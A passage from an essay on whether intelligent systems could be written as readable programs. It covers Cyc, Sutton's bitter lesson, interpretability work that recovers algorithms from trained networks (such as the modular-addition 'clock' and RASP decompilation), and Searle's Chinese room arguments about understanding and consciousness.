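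Stockfish's alpha-beta search, which has a short, general description, is still ordinary code that people wrote and understand. Training supplied the part that consists of many small judgements. Russell's partial programming divides the work in the same way.

### Cyc

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to write down common sense. Lenat (1995) gives examples: people have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Encyclopedias leave such facts out because their readers already know them. Lenat planned to enter about a million such facts by hand, after which he expected Cyc to be able to learn much of the rest by reading.

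*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how the staff found these facts. They took ordinary sentences and asked what the writer expected readers to know. If a sentence describes someone leading a horse into a barn while "its head" is wet, "its" refers to the horse, but if "its roof" is wet, "its" refers to the barn. So Cyc needed the facts that horses have heads and barns have roofs. The staff then made each fact as general as they could. For example, the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing form about 100 million pairs, and Cyc needed facts about them such as that a moose is not a mouse. The staff covered all the pairs with one rule: two groups in the biological classification have no members in common unless one is part of the other.

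Cyc can infer that a parent who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. It starts by assuming that the parent isn't smiling, then combines its rules: a daughter is a child, people love their children, a first step is an achievement, the achievements of loved ones make people happy, and happy people smile. Together these rules imply that the parent is smiling, which contradicts the assumption, so the assumption must be false. Cyc can list every step of the inference and the source of every rule, which no neural network could do in 1984.

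Most of these rules are only usually true, so long arguments are unreliable. If each step is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, a 100-step argument is right only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Cyc therefore collects arguments for and against a conclusion and compares them.

Speed was a worse problem. Cyc's logical language could express almost anything people say, but its general method of proof was so slow that more than a million queries in a row timed out. The team eventually turned that method off and relied on specialised reasoners, which grew in number from 20 in 1989 to more than 1,100. One handles chains such as "Austin is in Texas, which is in the United States", and another solves quadratic equations. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the team asked human experts how they avoided such long reasoning, and often wrote another reasoner from their answers. This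 history fits the Dreyfuses' suspicion that everyday understanding has no general theory.

Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) puts Cyc's total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or about $7 per assertion and 60 assertions per person per working day. In 1986, Lenat had estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice as much. The doubled estimate of 2,000 person-years was right, but Cyc ended up with about 60 times as many assertions as the doubled estimate of 500,000 rules.

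The self-sustaining learning Lenat predicted never began. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc was ready for commercial use after 31 years. Liu finds no evidence that it was ever generally intelligent, and adds that the company's secrecy made matters worse. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, is more sympathetic and thinks AI researchers still have to achieve what Lenat attempted. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc a "magnificent experiment" that showed the need for more than logic.

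If each assertion counts as one line, Cyc is ten times as long as the three million lines that Hillis's estimate implies for an intelligent machine. Either his estimate was much too low or Cyc's assertions were the wrong kind of material. Lenat and Marcus give some support to the second explanation, because they doubt that even English can express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener.

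Still, Cyc was one project, built on one kind of logic. It also had to earn money, and Lenat says in MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* that perhaps half of its funding advanced its main goal. Cyc's failure is good evidence that writing down common sense as logical rules is extremely hard, but it is much weaker evidence about programs that handle probabilities or learn their own concepts.

### The bitter lesson

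The computer scientist Rich Sutton thinks projects like Cyc fail for a general reason. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first. Progress then slows, and a more general method overtakes the system by using the greater computing power that has become available. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

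Sutton argues that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" because the outside world is, so nobody will ever finish writing down how space, objects and other people behave. He concludes that people should build in only methods that can discover such things, and he thinks search and learning are the two that keep improving with more computation.

Stockfish fits this pattern closely, while Deep Blue is harder to classify. Sutton counts it as a victory for massive search, but its designers spent most of the time between the two matches on hand-written chess knowledge. They also more than doubled the number of chips, so we can't tell from the matches which change mattered more.

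Sutton's lesson is an argument against writing knowledge by hand. It doesn't favour neural networks in particular, though people sometimes cite it in support of them. The statistical methods that won in speech recognition were hidden Markov models, which are not neural networks, and the search in a chess program is ordinary code. The methods he recommends are themselves programs that people can understand and write.

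The lesson also describes which approach wins as computers get cheaper. A method that always loses under those conditions could still do the job, given enough time. The failures of Cyc and its competitors, like those of GOFAI in general, are weak evidence that people can't write the program directly, because these projects lacked both the understanding and the labour that would have made success likely.

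### A short method with long results

Sutton's advice, like Waltz's, separates a method of learning from what it learns. The method can be much shorter, since gradient descent takes a few lines of code, while GPT-3 has 175 billion weights.

*Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to the physicist Michael Nielsen's online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, estimates how long a learning method as good as the brain's might be. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits. If half of these differences concern the brain, the distinctive part of human thinking needs at most 125 million bits to describe. Nielsen compares this to 25 million English words, about 30 times the length of the King James Bible. Converted in the same way as Hillis's estimate, 125 million bits would fill about 390,000 lines of code. Nielsen thinks a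 group of specialists could perhaps understand that much between them.

The figure may be far too high, because many of the differences could be minor adjustments. It may also be too low, because it leaves out everything people share with chimpanzees, which Nielsen admits are remarkable thinkers. And DNA can be short partly because a living cell already contains the machinery that turns it into a brain, which a programmer would have to replace with a substitute.

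The evidence for a short method is limited. Nielsen cites the experiment with rewired ferrets, but the tests of their vision were crude. He also cites Minsky's opposing view that intelligence comes from the brain's many specialised systems, not a single principle. Nielsen replies that comets, planets and stars also move very differently, yet one law of gravity explains all their motions. His analogy shows that variety can have a simple cause, but not that the brain's variety does.

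Nielsen doubts that anyone will ever write an artificial intelligence in less than a thousand lines of code. He recommends acting as if a short program existed, because optimists try more things. He also quotes the mathematician Jack Schwartz, who thought some of the necessary advances might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away".

### Whether unreadable contents were inevitable

Even if people can understand a learning method, they may not be able to understand what it produces. Critics of modern AI often call its weights "giant inscrutable matrices" and argue that researchers should look for a kind of system that is easier to understand. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn replied in a 2023 essay, *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, that a much more understandable alternative probably doesn't exist.

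1a3orn imagines a universe in which only networks can be intelligent. Animals there become cleverer by growing more neurons, and engineers spend decades on specialised programs that simple networks eventually outperform. That universe would look just like ours, which 1a3orn takes as a reason to think that intelligence probably requires networks, though not as proof. But a universe in which networks are merely the easiest kind of intelligence to find would look the same. 1a3orn considers this alternative, which predicts that people who work out how part of a network operates will be able to write that part as ordinary code.

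In the essay, 1a3orn also argues, clearly correctly, that a network stored as a file of weights is easier to study than a brain or a physical device. Neurons in a brain fire at different times, and even measuring one connection could be difficult in a device that stored its weights as electrical properties. Anyone with a file of weights can copy it, inspect every number and run it again.

In the argument that matters most for the rewriting claim, 1a3orn expects any model that predicts human writing as well as GPT-4 to be hard to understand, whatever it is made of. People write about everything that exists and much that doesn't, so the model has to represent an enormous amount. This shows more convincingly that the model must be large than that it must be unreadable. Probably nobody has read all 30 million assertions in Cyc, yet a person can look up any one of them and correct it. We have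 no example, though, of a system as readable as Cyc and as capable as GPT-4.

In August 2025, readers of the forum LessWrong debated whether intelligent systems were always bound to be inscrutable. Few thought that programmers should enter facts by hand, such as the fact that tyres are usually black. Some argued that intelligence has to weigh huge amounts of uncertain numerical evidence, so any working system will contain something much like a giant matrix. Others thought that a different learning method might have stored its concepts in a known format, so that people could find the one for tyres even among a billion others. One compromise was that a system's picture of the world could be unreadable as long as people could read its goals.

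Some readers cited a theorem by the AI researcher Shane Legg, which implies that no simple algorithm can learn to predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity. The theorem doesn't rule out a long predictor that people could read. A predictor also may not need to handle every such sequence, since the world may not produce them all.

Another answer came from software security, where engineers restrict how they build a program because it can be hopeless to prove anything about arbitrary code afterwards. Even a readable program can do things that nobody can predict. In the Collatz problem, for example, a program starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, otherwise triples it and adds one, and repeats. Starting from 7, it reaches 1 after 16 steps, but nobody has proved that it gets there from every starting number.

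### A million meaningless names

Code can also be as hard to read as weights. In a related exchange, one side pointed out that a network may add numbers on a clock face by combining waves, while a programmer can write

(a + b) % 12

which adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 12. The other side replied that this line is easy to read because it contains no unexplained quantities, and that no program for a realistic task would be like that. A fairer comparison would be between a network that classifies images with 100 million weights and 5 million lines of Python that do the same job with a million meaningless variable names. The Python would be easier to understand, but not by much.

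The difference could be larger than that. If someone needed an hour to work out what each variable meant, naming all of them would take 500 person-years, a quarter of the labour that went into Cyc. Spending an hour on each weight would take 50,000 person-years. But this comparison assumes that each variable has a meaning of its own. If a variable does something useful only in combination with thousands of others, naming it won't help, and the program will be about as hard to understand as the network.

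Defenders of code replied that it is discrete, so people can prove things about it and use tools that simplify it without changing its behaviour. Suppose the program contains these lines:

if q7 > 3: z2 = x + 0  
otherwise: z2 = x

A tool can prove that both lines give z2 the same value and replace them with "z2 = x", even though nobody knows what q7 means. Millions of such steps could remove a lot of clutter. The other side answered that these steps would not remove the complexity of the visual world, in which people recognise tens of thousands of kinds of object. It also objected that proofs can't establish what a program will do in the real world, because no formal system contains the real world.

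A proof that a program never deletes a file is useful, and such proofs are usually easier to obtain for code than for a network. But proving that a program recognises every cat requires an exact definition of a cat, and someone who had that definition could have written the classifier from it. Some properties of networks can also be proved. For example, the small exclusive-or network provably tolerates small changes to its numbers.

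### Programs written by AI agents

Lenat's team had to write its assertions by hand and found that adding people generally reduced its total output. AI agents, language models that can write, run and correct code by themselves, have eased that limit on how much can be written. In February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini reported that 16 copies of the company's Claude model had written a compiler of about 100,000 lines for about $20,000. A compiler translates a programming language into instructions for a processor, and this one could compile the core of the Linux operating system. At the same price per line, a program with as many lines as Cyc has assertions would cost about $6 million, compared with $200 million for Cyc.

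But people have understood compilers for decades. The agents had large sets of tests, and could compare their results with those of an existing compiler. Nobody has a specification of common sense, or a complete test for it. Agents could very quickly write rules like Cyc's, such as that people have to be awake to eat, because language models already contain this kind of knowledge. Someone would still have to decide what form the rules should take, how to combine them when they conflict, and whether anything important was missing.

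Cheap labour also doesn't guarantee that anyone understands the result. If agents wrote 30 million lines of working code that no person could follow, the program would be as opaque as the sorting programs that Hillis evolved, and it would not support the rewriting claim.

Agents make future failures more informative. Cyc may have failed because it needed more labour, a better form than logic, or both. If researchers used agents to try many forms at Cyc's scale or larger, and every form fell far short of trained networks, a shortage of labour would no longer explain the result. The researchers might still have missed a form that works, so the result wouldn't prove that none exists.

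## Whether a trained network can be rewritten as a readable program

People who can't write an intelligent program directly could still use search to find a network that works, rewrite its algorithm as code and discard the network. Researchers have done this for small networks trained on exact tasks, but they have so far recovered only fragments of the algorithms in language models.

### Addition by rotation

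One of the best-understood trained networks adds pairs of numbers modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after division by 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with about 227,000 weights on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it got nearly all of those right too. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". A memorised list of answers can't explain success on new pairs, so the weights had to contain some method of adding.

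The method treats numbers as angles. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, so each step of 1 covers k/113 of a full turn. Multiples of 113 drop out automatically, because 113 steps make exactly k full turns. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine and adds two angles with the identities of school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)  
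sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

It then gives every candidate answer c a score, which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

For example, 100 + 50 = 150, which leaves a remainder of 37. With k = 14, the number 100 lies at 140.2° and 50 lies at 70.1°. The identities give

cosine: (−0.768)(0.341) − (0.640)(0.940) = −0.864  
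sine: (0.640)(0.341) + (−0.768)(0.940) = −0.504

These are the cosine and sine of 210.3°, which is where 37 lies.

One frequency would be unreliable, because 45 is only about 3° from 37 on this circle. The network therefore used five frequencies and added their scores. The table weights them equally, but the network does so only roughly.

| Candidate answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
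|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 45 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

The total depends only on the distance between a candidate and the correct answer, and no wrong answer gets more than 2.6. The algorithm therefore fits on one line: choose the c from 0 to 112 with the largest sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over the five values of k. That line runs without the network and gets all 12,769 pairs right. The task already had a short program, (a + b) % 113, and Nanda and colleagues found the one that this network carries out instead.

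The researchers tested this explanation by altering the network. Of its 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency. When the researchers replaced those units' activity with the formula, the error rose by only 3% and the accuracy did not change. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network perform much worse, whereas removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70%. The rest of the output was evidently not helping, and may have been left over from memorising.

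Other networks learn to add in other ways. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) calls the rotation method the "clock" and mentions an alternative called the "pizza". A single network can also contain more than one algorithm in parallel, so nobody can tell which algorithms a network uses from its correct answers alone.

Multiplication modulo 113 looked much harder to interpret at first, because the same analysis found many frequencies instead of a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the extra frequencies came from the analysis. Multiplication becomes addition of exponents if each number is written as a power of some fixed number. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which leaves a remainder of 1, just as 8 does. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the network again has only a few frequencies, and its algorithm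 is a clock like the one for addition.

### Extracting code automatically

Working out the addition network took a lot of manual work. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated the whole process for small recurrent networks that process lists of numbers. Their method looks for the smallest network that does a task perfectly and simplifies its weights. It then records the network's internal state at every step. If the states form tight clusters or a regular grid, the method labels them with bits or whole numbers and searches for the shortest formulas that lead from one state to the next.

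A network that had learned to add binary numbers had four clusters of states, which stood for two bits. The method turned it into a Python program with these two lines at its centre:

next_a = b ^ c ^ d  
next_b = b + c + d > 1

Here c and d are the current digits of the two numbers, b is the carry, a is the output digit and ^ means exclusive-or. This is the ordinary way to add binary numbers by hand. The researchers used a verification tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers, not just those in the tests.

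The method produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. The researchers included only tasks that their networks had learned perfectly, so the method failed on the other 30 because it couldn't extract the code. Given examples of inputs and outputs, GPT-4 Turbo wrote correct programs for 30 of the 62 tasks, but it missed 13 that the extraction method solved. Some of the method's failures look repairable. In one task, a few wrong entries in the table of states kept it from finding a formula that a person could see. In others, such as finding the most common number in a list, the network stored a continuous quantity that doesn't round to a whole number.

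The simplification step can determine whether the resulting code is readable. Without it, the program from a network that adds the last five numbers in a list contained lines like "next_d = −b+e−x+472", and its answer was "−d+483". After simplification, the program stored the last five numbers and added them up. Bates worried that training leaves a network's neurons reordered and rescaled, but in this case a routine calculation undid that kind of disorder.

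### Programs compiled into transformers, and recovered from them

Work on transformers began in the opposite direction, from program to network. RASP is a small programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. "Select" chooses which positions in a text to read, "aggregate" combines what they contain, and other operations work on each position separately. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer, much as Bates's software does with a Turing machine's table.

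According to *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), the compiler's designers wanted compiled transformers for testing interpretability tools, since people already know what program a compiled network contains. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) used the compiler to produce pairs of programs and weights, then trained another network to translate the weights back into code. But compiled networks are easier to read than trained ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that their attention is all-or-nothing and that they often have more layers than they need.

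Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, recovered programs from small transformers that they had trained in the normal way. They first translated each network exactly into a dialect of RASP, which is possible if the standard step that rescales the network's activity can be replaced by a simpler one. The exact program lists every path that information can take through the layers, so for a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, it had 16,201,616 lines. The researchers then removed every part that made no difference to the output, which left three lines that count the characters and choose the one with the highest count.

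Whether a trained network can be rewritten as a readable program depends on how well the network generalises. Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150.

| Type of task | Result on longer inputs | Networks the method could rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms such as sorting and copying | good | 8 of 8 |
| Algorithms such as sorting and copying | poor | 0 of 3 |
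| Formal languages, such as correctly nested brackets | good | 9 of 14 |
| Formal languages, such as correctly nested brackets | poor | 0 of 3 |

This pattern makes sense because a network with a general rule contains something short to find, while a network that works only on familiar lengths probably relies on many narrower rules. But the researchers count a program as successful if it agrees with the network on at least 90% of inputs, so a successful program may differ on up to one input in ten. Smolensky expected approximate descriptions of this sort. The results therefore show that trained networks often come close to carrying out a short program, but not that they always do so exactly.

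Huang and colleagues doubt that anyone could express a whole language model as a simple RASP program, because the model's training data are so varied. They think such a model may contain short programs for particular tasks. Their extracted program for copying a string uses a mechanism that other researchers have found in real language models. The mechanism finds the last place where the current word occurred and repeats the word that followed it.

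### Circuits in language models

Researchers studying a language model usually look for a circuit, the part of the network responsible for one behaviour. Circuits in ordinary models tend to be large or incomplete. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) mentions one method that needed thousands of units and hundreds of thousands of connections for a single behaviour. Another method, "attribution graphs", works on commercial models, but it needs a new analysis for each prompt and doesn't fully explain where the model's attention goes.

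Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the training instead. After every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, until about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. Each unit then has few connections, so it is harder for the model to spread one concept over many units. The models learned to predict Python code. For 20 simple choices, such as whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could still make the choice. On average these circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

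The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes double from single, and an attention head then copies the type of the opening mark to the end of the string. Freezing everything outside a circuit at its average activity preserved the behaviour, and freezing only the circuit destroyed it.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging the number of opening brackets over the whole text and comparing the result with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.15, the circuit works on a text of 10 symbols, where a nested list with two opening brackets averages 0.2 and a flat list averages 0.1. In a text of 40 symbols, the nested list averages only 0.05, so the circuit classifies it as flat. Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit, and the full model made it. Ordinary models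 of similar ability also made it, which suggests that they use a similar method. Predicting mistakes is better evidence that the circuit describes the model's method than predicting correct answers, since any correct program for the task would give the correct answers.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues could not keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than GPT-3 has, and don't expect them ever to match the best systems. The circuits explain only twenty choices between two continuations, a tiny part of writing Python. A circuit passed if it typically gave the right continuation a probability of about 86%. Three of the circuits each took a researcher roughly a day to understand.

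*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary models. Sparse training thus produces networks that are closer to readable programs, but the result does not show whether a capable model could be one.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

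Training may also cause much of the disorder in ordinary networks. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that produce the same image of a skull. Each network calculates a pixel's colour from its position, so running it on every pixel draws the whole picture.

The original network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by picking their favourites from 15 variations. The image's ancestors became symmetrical early on, later looked like a face, and then turned into a skull, though nobody had set out to make one. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then took a second network with the same layers, started it from random weights, and trained it by gradient descent until it drew the same picture.

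Each unit has a value for every pixel, so its activity can also be displayed as a picture. In the bred network, symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. Changing one weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the units show an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appears only in the final image. Changing any weight distorts the skull, but not in a meaningful way.

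Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network stores one regularity, such as symmetry, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. The bred network comes close to the opposite, a "unified factored representation". Kumar and colleagues compare the trained network to code full of copied fragments, and the bred network to code that defines each function once.

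Both skulls come from networks with the same units, connections and output, so the disorder in one of them must come from how the search arrived at its weights. Aiming at a fixed target may matter more here than using gradients. In an earlier experiment that Kumar and colleagues cite, the evolutionary method behind Picbreeder had to reproduce finished images as fixed targets, without people choosing along the way, and it produced networks with more units and connections than the original ones.

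The evidence is narrow, however. Each network draws one picture, and the paper examines only the skull and two other images closely. The layers came from the bred network, so they suited its solution. Picbreeder's search was far from blind, because people guided it and people like symmetry. The trained skull network might also have hidden order, as the multiplication network did. Kumar and colleagues looked at the units from other angles and changed many weights together, and still found disorder. That makes a simple hidden order unlikely, but doesn't rule out that a cleverer description would reveal some.

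A simple function shows why the organisation matters even when the output is perfect. Let r(x) be x for positive numbers and 0 for all others. Then both of these formulas give the size of x without its sign when every weight is 1:

unified: y = k · (r(x) + r(−x))  
fractured: y = p · r(x) + q · r(−x)

Training the unified version on positive numbers until k is 1.2 changes its output for negative numbers to match. In the fractured version, only p changes, which breaks the symmetry. In large trained networks, the pieces also share units, so training on one half disturbs the other. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeatedly trained networks on one half of such a function, first towards a new slope and then back. Networks they had built by hand to be unified preserved their output on the other half much better than trained ones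 did, but this advantage disappeared if the new slope was too different from the old one. Picbreeder networks had a similar advantage with images.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models are fractured too. They report that GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers but counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten animals. GPT-4 gets both right, which could mean that it has one method for adding or that it has seen more examples. If training causes the fracturing, better training might prevent it, and *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes an extra training goal meant to steer gradient descent towards unified representations.

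### Better tools or a mass of special cases

There are two ways to interpret this partial success. One is that most trained networks contain fairly short programs and researchers need better tools to find them. The network for multiplication modulo 113 supports this, since it seemed unreadable until someone listed the numbers in the right order. The program that shrank from 16 million lines to three also supports it.

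Alternatively, much of what a network has learned may be a mass of special cases with no shorter description. Kumar and colleagues cite a network that learned to track the positions of pieces in the board game Othello with many local rules. One such rule is that if A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the opponent. They also cite evidence that Claude adds 36 and 59 partly with a rough rule that a number around 40 plus a number around 50 makes about 92. Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

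Compiled networks could help decide between these views. Researchers could hide known programs in networks whose weights resemble trained ones, then count how many their tools recover. If the tools missed most of them, failing to find a short program in a language model would be weak evidence that none exists. If the tools recovered nearly all of them and still found nothing short in a language model, special cases would become the better explanation.

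Another useful measurement would be how long a program has to be to reproduce a given share of a language model's predictions. If better tools kept reducing that length, and the resulting programs predicted the model's mistakes on new text, that would favour the view that short programs exist. If each further percentage point required more rules than the last, and new tools made little difference, that would favour the view that the model relies on many special cases. This second result could never be conclusive, because no general method can prove that a large object lacks a much shorter description. But a single good program would settle the question for the behaviour it covered.

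Even if the special cases are real, the network may have learned them without the task requiring them. The rules of Othello, for example, fit on a page. The addition network at first memorised answers, and only later replaced them with rotation. So a failure to rewrite one network would not show that no readable program can do the same job.

A long list of special cases can also be readable, as Cyc's assertions are, if each case can be changed without affecting the others. If the cases are entangled, the claim that a network can be rewritten as a readable program is weaker. To test for entanglement, someone could edit one rule in an extracted program, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the two still behave alike.

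## Whether the form matters for understanding and consciousness

Suppose researchers rewrote an entire brain as a readable program that could do everything the person could. Anyone who judges intelligence by what a system can do would call the program intelligent. It could still lack understanding, if its words meant nothing to it, or consciousness, if it had no subjective experience. People have both, and their brains are networks, so perhaps the network form provides something that behaviour doesn't reveal.

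### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument that no program can understand anything just by running, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He directed it at software that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but the program can answer "no" because it stores a description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some AI researchers held that such a program literally understood the story.

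Searle imagines running a computer program by hand. He sits in a locked room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rule book in English. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols. He identifies them only by shape, and the rules tell him which symbols to pass back. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them. He has everything that the program gives a computer, so he concludes that the computer doesn't understand the symbols either.

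Many critics reply that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. He answers that he could memorise the rule book and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This answer is weaker than it looks, because one head might contain two systems. Similarly, a Mac and a PC simulated on it share a processor but have different abilities.

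Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, reduced the argument to three premises: programs consist of formal rules (syntax), minds have contents (semantics), and syntax is not enough for semantics. He concluded that a program is not enough for a mind. To support the third premise, he argued that nothing in the shuffling of symbols makes one interpretation correct. He imagined treating the Chinese symbols as chess moves while someone at the window takes them for stock-market predictions.

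In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) describe a circuit with the same ambiguity. Its output is 5 volts only when both inputs are 5 volts. The circuit computes "and" if 5 volts stands for 1, but "or" if 0 volts stands for 1. The ambiguity affects networks as well as programs, since exchanging 0 and 1 turns "a differs from b" into "a equals b" in both the one-line program and the three-unit network for exclusive-or. Larger systems leave less freedom of interpretation, since a Chinese conversation interpreted as chess would almost certainly contain illegal moves.

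Searle accepts that machines can think, because he considers brains to be machines. He thinks a brain produces thought through its particular biochemistry, and that any other thinking machine would need equivalent causal powers. A simulation of digestion can't digest a pizza, and he sees no more reason to expect a simulated brain to think. But a simulated calculator does add, so the argument depends heavily on whether thinking is more like digestion or addition.

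### Tokens and patterns

Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, finds Searle's argument plausible against symbolic programs but much less so against networks. In a typical symbolic program, the token ELEPHANT stands for elephants and is also the object the rules manipulate. It has no internal structure that matters, and a programmer could rename it throughout without changing what the program does. In a network with distributed representations, the rules apply to single units and connections, which mean nothing by themselves, while only patterns of activity stand for concepts.

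Chalmers also argues that Searle's third premise is false as it stands. Neurons and atoms follow the laws of physics without regard to meaning, yet brains have thoughts about things. He proposes the narrower premise that following rules at one level can't give meaning to objects at that level. For example, the rules of grammar apply to words but don't supply their meanings. This premise counts against the symbol ELEPHANT having meaning, but not against a pattern in a network or a brain having it.

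The distinction between symbolic and subsymbolic systems doesn't depend on the hardware. Chalmers classes a network with one unit per concept as symbolic, while a distributed network is subsymbolic even if it runs as software on a laptop. A high-level program, with its named variables, is clearly symbolic.

Chalmers thinks a pattern's internal structure helps to give it meaning. In the invented bird network described earlier, swapping the patterns for sparrow and trout would make the network class trout as flying. But the patterns matter only in relation to one another and to the weights. Reversing every plus and minus sign in both the patterns and the weights leaves all the outputs unchanged, even though the robin's pattern is now its opposite. If meaning comes from relations of this kind, symbolic tokens could have it too, since a program's rules connect ELEPHANT with GREY and TRUNK. Chalmers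 calls this the most promising reply for symbolic AI, but thinks it would require a new account of how single tokens stand for things.

Like Smolensky, he counts a system as subsymbolic only if it has no exact symbolic description at a higher level. If researchers could rewrite a network exactly as rules over meaningful variables, then by this standard the network would have no better claim to understanding than the readable code.

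### The Chinese gym

Searle had already rejected the idea that networks escape his argument. In the 1990 article, he replaced the room with a gymnasium full of men who speak only English and do the work of a network's units and connections. Together they could give correct answers in Chinese, but none of them would understand the language, and Searle saw no way for the whole gym to learn what the words mean. He added that one man could do all their calculations in sequence, since a serial computer can carry out any parallel computation.

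Law (1994) replies in *Searle, Subsymbolic Functionalism and Synthetic Intelligence* that no single neuron understands Chinese either, so the men's ignorance proves nothing. That seems right. Searle can still answer that neurons have causal powers the men lack, but this is a claim about biology, and the gym provides no further evidence for it.

Law nevertheless agrees that an isolated gym would understand nothing, because its words would have no connection to the things they name. The remedy would be to give the network sensors as its only source of input and let its output act on the world. A particular object would then cause a particular pattern of activity, to which the network could attach a word. Law thinks symbolic programs can't acquire meaning this way, because their users supply all the interpretation.

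This contrast is hard to defend, because a program can also receive input from a camera or a thermometer, so the temperature of a room can set the value of a variable named "temperature". Chalmers has a different objection, which applies to networks too. He argues that connections to the world explain how a symbol refers to something outside the system, but Searle is concerned with inner content, which Searle thinks a brain kept alive in a vat would still have.

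### The brain and the lookup table

In *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness*, Tomasik (2014) says that a system's algorithm can affect what kind of consciousness it has, but not whether it is conscious at all. He thinks that consciousness is computation from its own point of view, and he counts any lawlike change from one condition to another as computation. Since this includes every physical process, he thinks everything has at least a trace of consciousness. He also thinks consciousness in general is too basic to depend on a particular architecture, such as the connections between a brain's thalamus and cortex, because a different implementation could perform the same functions.

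Tomasik contrasts a brain with a giant lookup table that stores an answer to every question. When a person answers, the brain's auditory areas, speech areas and networks that broadcast information widely all become active. The table just finds the question and prints the stored reply. Tomasik would grant the table some vague form of consciousness, though a shallower one than the brain's. Nobody could build such a table, because an alphabet of 30 characters allows 30¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷, strings of 100 characters, and the universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ electrons. But the example shows that identical answers don't imply identical processes.

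By this standard, a high-level program would have the same kind of consciousness as a brain if it ran the same algorithm, and probably a different kind if it got its answers another way. A program that matched only the brain's behaviour might resemble the lookup table more than the brain.

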